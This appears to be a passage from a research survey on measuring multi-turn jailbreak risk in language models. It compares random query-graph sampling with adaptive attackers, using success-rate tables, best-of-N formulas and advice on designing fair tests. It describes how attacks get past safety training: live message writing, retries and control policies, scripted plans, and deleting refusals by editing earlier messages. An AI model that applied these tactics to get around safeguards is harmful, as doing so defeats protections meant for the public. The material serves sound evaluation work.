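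Lin and colleagues also used the warnings to defend three models against live attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%, almost the same as with an existing defence that also uses the conversation history (45.7%). If the system had caught 88.3% of these failures and stopped every conversation it flagged, the success rate would have fallen to about 8%. Probably, then, either the forecasts were less accurate on live attacks or the warnings often failed to prevent the harmful reply.

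### Choosing what a node should stand for

| Node | Advantages | Costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One query | Every model gets the same test, and developers can replay the questions that caused a failure | The graph leaves out the replies and any question that nobody prepared |
| Label of the latest reply | A few numbers show how often models escalate, recover or keep failing | Each model and style of questioning needs its own matrix, which hides the effect of particular questions |
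| Cluster of transcripts | A program can search for dangerous paths that nobody has tried | Clusters may be hard to interpret, and attacks may lead outside them |
| Whole transcript | A forecast can use everything said so far | Training needs thousands of labelled conversations, and the forecast may not carry over to new attacks |

Query nodes are best for comparing models because the tester controls the questions and the sampling. Reply labels are better for finding out what happens after the first mistake, which matters because a model that usually recovers gives its developers a different problem from one that keeps giving more detail.

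A tester can use both approaches, because conversations drawn from a query graph can also supply a transition matrix. A test the size of C3LLM's, with 68 targets, 50 conversations per target and four transitions per conversation, gives 13,600 transitions per model and rule. The tester should report the harm rate directly from the conversations, since a count doesn't depend on any assumption about memory. The matrix can help explain the result, or give a provisional estimate for slightly longer conversations.

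Storing both the query and the reply label in each node requires far more data. A hundred queries and three labels make 300 nodes, while 50 five-turn conversations produce only 250 replies. Grouping the queries into a few types and estimating a separate matrix for each type is more practical.

Clusters are worth trying for finding weak points if people read the conversations in each cluster and the tester includes some adversarial conversations. Forecasts from the whole transcript suit live monitoring, where a warning can trigger a closer check instead of ending the conversation. Neither method should replace a random sample for estimating a harm rate.

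## Comparing the estimate with attackers who adapt

A harm rate is an average over randomly drawn conversations, but an attacker looks for the conversations that work. In three-turn conversations at the imaginary bakery, the free-endpoint path rule gives a harm rate of 23%, but an attacker who knows the path B, D, T or the path C, D, T can get the recipe every time.

### Why an upper bound doesn't limit an attacker

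A tester who gets the recipe in 12 of 50 conversations, a typical result at that rate, reports an interval of 13% to 38%. The upper end limits the average over all paths, and a single path can do far better than the average. How much better depends on how often the program draws it. Let *w* be the probability of drawing a path and *H* the probability that a conversation on it turns harmful. The path contributes *w* × *H* to the harm rate, so

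> *H* ≤ harm rate / *w*

The program draws B, D, T 11.5% of the time. Dividing 23% by 11.5% gives 200%, which is no limit at all.

Larger graphs leave much more room. With 100 queries and ten unused neighbours at every step, there are a million equally likely five-turn paths. If none of 50 sampled conversations turns harmful, the upper end of the interval is 7.1%, which is compatible with 71,000 paths that always work. (MTCR's bound is meant to hold for the worst path, but its formal guarantee covers little more than typing errors.)

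An attacker still has to find a path that works. Someone who draws bakery paths at random gets the recipe after 4.3 conversations on average, and can then repeat the successful path or publish it. If it were published, every reader who followed it would get the recipe, but the harm rate would stay at 23%. Attackers can also search faster by reading the replies. The answer to D mentions sugar and butter, so asking for the amounts is an obvious next step even for someone who has never seen T.

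### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker draws a new path for each conversation with a target whose harm rate is *p*. If the conversations are independent and the provider doesn't block the attacker, the probability of at least one success in *N* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for a constant risk per turn. At a harm rate of 10%, the attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 conversations.

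A tester can't apply this formula to the average harm rate over several targets. If half the targets have a harm rate of 20% and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is also 10%. Twenty conversations then have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful reply on a vulnerable target and no chance on the others, so the overall chance is 49%.

| How the targets produce a 10% average | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
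| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every target has a rate of 10% | 10% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Rates vary smoothly, with many close to zero | 10% | 58% | 80% |
| Half have a rate of 20%, half zero | 10% | 49% | 50% |
| One in ten always fails, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average rate, the result is highest when all the rates are equal. When rates differ, attackers waste many tries on targets where they have already succeeded or never will.

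Repetition also magnifies the uncertainty in each estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4, C3LLM's middle chemical or biological target had one harmful conversation out of 50, with an interval of 0.1% to 10.6%. Applying the formula to both ends of that interval gives a success rate between 1% and 89% over 20 conversations. Even a target with no harmful conversations out of 50 could have a success rate of up to 77% over 20 conversations.

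A tester who has already run *n* conversations on a target, *k* of them harmful, can estimate the success rate for any *N* up to *n* without new data:

> estimated success in *N* tries = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *N*) / C(*n*, *N*)

This is the chance that a random selection of *N* of those conversations includes a harmful one. If one conversation out of 50 is harmful, the chance is 40% for 20 tries. Averaging the result over all targets accounts for their differences without assuming how the rates vary.

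Larger numbers of tries require a model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the targets' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When *N* is large, the share of targets that are still safe after *N* tries is then roughly proportional to *N* to the power −α. This gives a simple way to extrapolate from *n* tries to *N*:

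> success after *N* tries ≈ 1 − (share still safe after *n* tries) × (*n* / *N*)^α

When α is small, many targets have success rates close to zero, so extra tries raise the overall success rate slowly. The smoothly varying rates in the table above have an α of 0.5, and 42% of those targets are still safe after 20 tries. The formula predicts 81% success after 100 tries, close to the exact figure of 80%.

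The team used 100 tries per target to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract (its introduction gives 1.25). A simple baseline had an error of 12.04 points. In simulations with 159 targets, estimates of α and β from 50 tries per target were almost as good as those from 1,000. C3LLM also has 50 conversations per target, but its estimate of α would be less precise because each main domain has only 28 or 40 targets.

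The beta distribution leaves no group of targets with a rate of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If half the targets really are safe, the actual success rate can't exceed 50%. Fifty conversations aren't enough to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 0.1%, so predictions for thousands of tries depend heavily on an assumption that can't be tested with this data.

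The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack did worse than another when both were allowed a single try, but better when both were allowed 15.

Model settings matter for the same reason. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature hardly changed the average success rate of a single try, except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how success rates varied across prompts. At a temperature of zero, a prompt gets nearly the same reply every time, so repeating it helps the attacker little.

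### What a fixed graph leaves out

Real attackers can do several things that a fixed query graph doesn't allow. The refusal-responsive rule covers a small part of this.

| What an attacker can do | What the refusal-responsive rule captures |
| --- | --- |
| Write a new question or reword an old one | Nothing, because every query comes from the prepared list |
| Use details from the model's reply | Only whether the model refused |
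| Go back to an earlier point and try again | Nothing, because a refusal stays in the conversation |
| Change the plan | Part of it, because milder questions become more likely after a refusal |
| Learn from earlier conversations | Nothing, because every conversation starts afresh |

New wording is the easiest of these to add. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes an optional layer that changes each query after the program draws it. A second language model could choose the changes based on the conversation so far. The interval would remain valid as long as the tester treated this model as part of the sampling procedure. In C3LLM's main experiments, the layer only added jailbreak text before queries.

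Prepared questions can refer to a reply in general terms. For example, "How much of each ingredient you just mentioned?" works whether the model mentioned butter or honey. But an attacker who only uses prepared questions can't ask about a surprising detail or point out that two answers contradict each other.

Many chat services let users edit an earlier message, which deletes everything after it, including any refusal. This could help an attacker considerably, since Li and colleagues found in their STAR experiments that adding a refusal to a conversation made the model less likely to comply. It is also sensible for an attacker to repeat a query in a new conversation or after deleting the refusal, because a model that samples its words at random may answer differently the second time. C3LLM never repeats a query, on the assumption that an adaptive attacker wouldn't send the same prompt twice.

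The interval requires independent conversations, and they would not be independent if the attacker learned from one to the next. A tester can avoid this problem by treating a whole series of conversations as one observation. With 50 series of 20 five-turn conversations, the interval would apply to the attacker's success over a whole series. This would require up to 5,000 replies per target instead of 250.

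### Prompts, control and search budget

An adaptive attack's results depend on how well the attacker writes, how it chooses its next step and how many tries it gets. Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to separate these effects. They divided five automated attacks into interchangeable parts, including one that writes messages, one that revises unsuccessful messages, and a control policy that determines whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

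The team ran every attack on 159 HarmBench requests with two budgets. The full budget used each attack's original settings, up to 50 messages to the model. The capped budget allowed ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter standard that required three judges to agree. These are the success rates against GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken:

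| Attack | When it writes its messages | Own judge, full budget | Own judge, capped budget | Three judges, full budget | Three judges, capped budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | In advance, with revisions | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | In advance, with revisions | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | During the conversation | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | In advance, with revisions | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
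| Crescendo | During the conversation | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |

Crescendo does better than Chain of Attack when both have the same budget cap and the same three judges, although Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo under its own judge and full budget. For the two attacks with the highest original scores, changing the judge affected the results even more than changing the budget.

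Under the strictest conditions, X-Teaming and Crescendo, the two attacks that write each message during the conversation, had the two highest success rates on all four models. Crescendo had the highest on GPT-4o and two Llama models, between 46% and 67%. X-Teaming had the highest on GPT-5, but its lead over Crescendo was seven percentage points on 159 requests, which could easily be due to chance.

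Zhang and colleagues then started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time. Using another attack's message writer reduced the success rate substantially, while changing the revision method or the control policy had a smaller effect. They conclude that message writing accounts for most of the variation. But the best writers also use the model's replies as input for each message, so the experiment doesn't show whether their advantage comes from better wording or from adapting to the replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that making better use of the replies may explain the advantage.

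The control policy can still make a large difference. When the team combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's revision method and control policy, the new attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models, and on several it improved on Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points.

Changing the overall plan may matter less than changing the wording. The team compared Crescendo's writer, which follows one general strategy with random variation, with X-Teaming's, which uses a different prepared strategy for each run. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming's eventually caught up. If this holds more widely, the lack of new plans in a query graph is a smaller problem than the lack of new wording.

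MultiBreak shows how well attacks can do without adapting to the target model's replies. Song and colleagues collected 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages. They generated most of the scripts with language models, kept those that succeeded often enough against a group of test models, and trained the generators on them. On GPT-4.1-mini, a GPT judge counted 80.4% of the scripts as successful on the first try, 91.2% within five tries and 93.2% within ten.

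These figures describe selected attacks, so they don't estimate how often typical conversations turn harmful. They are closer to the success rate of an attacker who reuses what worked before. Success rates also vary between scripts, so assuming equal rates is misleading. If every script had an 80.4% chance per try, five tries would succeed 99.97% of the time, but 8.8% of the scripts still failed after five tries and 6.8% after ten. If each further doubling of tries cut failures by the same proportion, about 3% would remain after 100 tries.

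### Human and trained attackers

Human testers provided some of the early evidence that conversations can defeat safety training. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported success rates above 70% for people who attacked defended models over several turns.

Song and colleagues later replayed that study's conversations on newer models, without the people who wrote them. On GPT-4.1-mini, the first-try success rate was 70% according to a GPT judge and 40% according to Llama Guard. For a small DeepSeek model, the corresponding rates were 5% and 29%. The replays measure how well old human conversations work on other models, but a person talking to those models could have tried a different approach when a message failed.

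A more recent paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), also compares human testers with fixed attacks. More than 500 people joined its competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Such a large group can make far more attempts than a fixed list contains, so the difference reflects effort as well as skill.

Trained attackers can succeed quickly. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025), an attacker called DialTree succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across 12 models in one five-turn conversation. Its success rate was 71% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 89.5% against Llama-3.3-70B.

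### High success from plans fixed in advance

Reacting to replies may be less important than these results suggest. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write an entire conversation before sending the first message. With one attempt per request, these conversations succeeded on an average of 75.0% of HarmBench requests across three models, and 80.1% of requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, they succeeded on 99.7% of the HarmBench requests within 20 attempts. The HarmBench results are more informative because most of the AdvBench requests were in the attacker's training data.

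The researchers argue that adapting to the model's replies can even weaken an attack. An attacker that builds on a cautious early answer may drift towards a harmless subject, while one that follows a fixed plan keeps the same aim whatever the model replies.

This is good evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't show that a fixed plan beats live adaptation. The attacker had already adapted during training, when it received rewards based on another model's replies. The comparison also put interactive attacks at a disadvantage. The team ran most of them against GPT-4.1-mini, saved their messages and sent the same messages to every test model, so those attacks couldn't adjust to the test model's replies.

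Attacks may succeed much less often when their messages are fixed in advance. In *SEMA*, saved Crescendo messages succeeded on 46% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o according to one judge, and on 32% according to a stricter one. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo live against GPT-4o on 159 HarmBench requests, it succeeded on 65% to 79%, depending on the budget and judge. The two studies used different judges and retry rules, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Still, SEMA's own attack succeeded on 77% of requests against GPT-4o according to the more lenient of its two judges, which is within the live range. Fixed plans may therefore be about as effective as live attacks on this model, even with a single attempt.

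SEMA's advantage was also smaller on a more robust model. Against gpt-oss-20b, its plans succeeded on 39% of HarmBench requests and the saved Crescendo messages on 35%, a difference that chance could easily explain. According to the stricter judge, both succeeded on 15%. In MT-JailBench, the best live attack succeeded more than twice as often as the best attack written in advance when the target was GPT-5, but only about 1.3 times as often when it was Llama-3-8B. Perhaps reacting matters more when a model is hard to attack, though two robust models are too few to confirm this.

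A query graph can represent a fixed plan if someone has written the messages and the similarity thresholds link them in the right order. If fixed plans can work this well, then part of the gap between a low harm rate and an attacker's success comes from the choice of questions. C3LLM's generators wrote questions related to the target, but nobody selected the questions for success or trained the generators to write more successful ones. Even if a graph included a very effective plan, a random path would rarely follow it from beginning to end.

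### A matched comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the measurements are valid. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair. Comparing the harm rate for one five-turn conversation with an attacker's success rate within 50 messages has the same problem.

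A fair test of random paths against adaptive attackers would keep these things equal:

- **Targets.** Every method gets the same list, and the tester records a result for each target.
- **Model.** The dated version, temperature, system instructions and safety filters stay the same.
- **Judge.** One judge applies one definition of harm to every reply. (*SEMA* scores only the last reply, while C3LLM counts a harmful reply at any turn.)
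- **Turns.** Every conversation has the same maximum length.
- **Total queries.** The count includes retries, deleted messages and abandoned conversations.

With a budget of 250 queries per target, for example, the random method gets 50 conversations of five turns, while an adaptive attacker can divide the queries between new conversations and retries. Both stop after the first harmful reply, and the tester records how many queries each used. The tester then plots the share of targets on which each method has succeeded against the number of queries, so the comparison doesn't depend on one arbitrary budget.

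Preparation is harder to equalise. A trained attacker may have sent many thousands of messages to other models before the test, and a human tester has experience that can't be counted in queries. Whoever runs the test should report this preparation separately.

The report should include the average success rate per conversation and the success rate within *N* conversations. If it also names the most effective path, the tester needs to run that path again. Suppose every path has a 30% chance of harm. If the tester runs each of 50 paths once, about 15 will succeed, and each of those will appear to work every time. Twenty new runs of one of them would probably give a rate much closer to 30%.

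To test whether reacting to replies helps an attacker, the tester could give the same message writer two tasks with the same budget. In one, it reads each reply before writing the next message. In the other, it writes the whole conversation without seeing any replies. A difference in success would then come from access to the replies. Neither MT-JailBench nor SEMA reports this comparison.

The analysis should compare the methods target by target, as with C3LLM's own rules. If two methods get different results on 14 of 68 targets, at least 12 of those 14 must favour the same method for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

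*How catastrophic is your LLM?* doesn't compare its query-graph estimates with attackers who adapt. Neither of its baselines writes messages during the conversation, and the paper describes them as not directly comparable with its intervals. The studies of attackers discussed here don't include a query graph.

The closest published figures come from C3LLM and DialTree, which both use five-turn conversations, HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. For Claude Sonnet 4, C3LLM reported a median harm rate of 2% for chemical and biological targets and at most 32% for cybercrime, while DialTree reported 71%. However, DialTree used 200 requests from a wider range of subjects, counted only replies with the highest score on a five-point scale, and reported an average instead of a median. If both teams kept their results for each request, they could compare results on the requests that appear in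 both studies without running new conversations.

MT-JailBench would suit a full test because it already accepts attacks that plan their messages in advance. A random path could be added as a sixth attack, with no revisions or retries. The current cap of ten messages per request would allow only two five-turn paths, giving a 19% chance of success on a target with a 10% harm rate. Raising the cap to 250 messages per request would allow 50 paths, but each method would then require up to 39,750 messages per model across the 159 requests.
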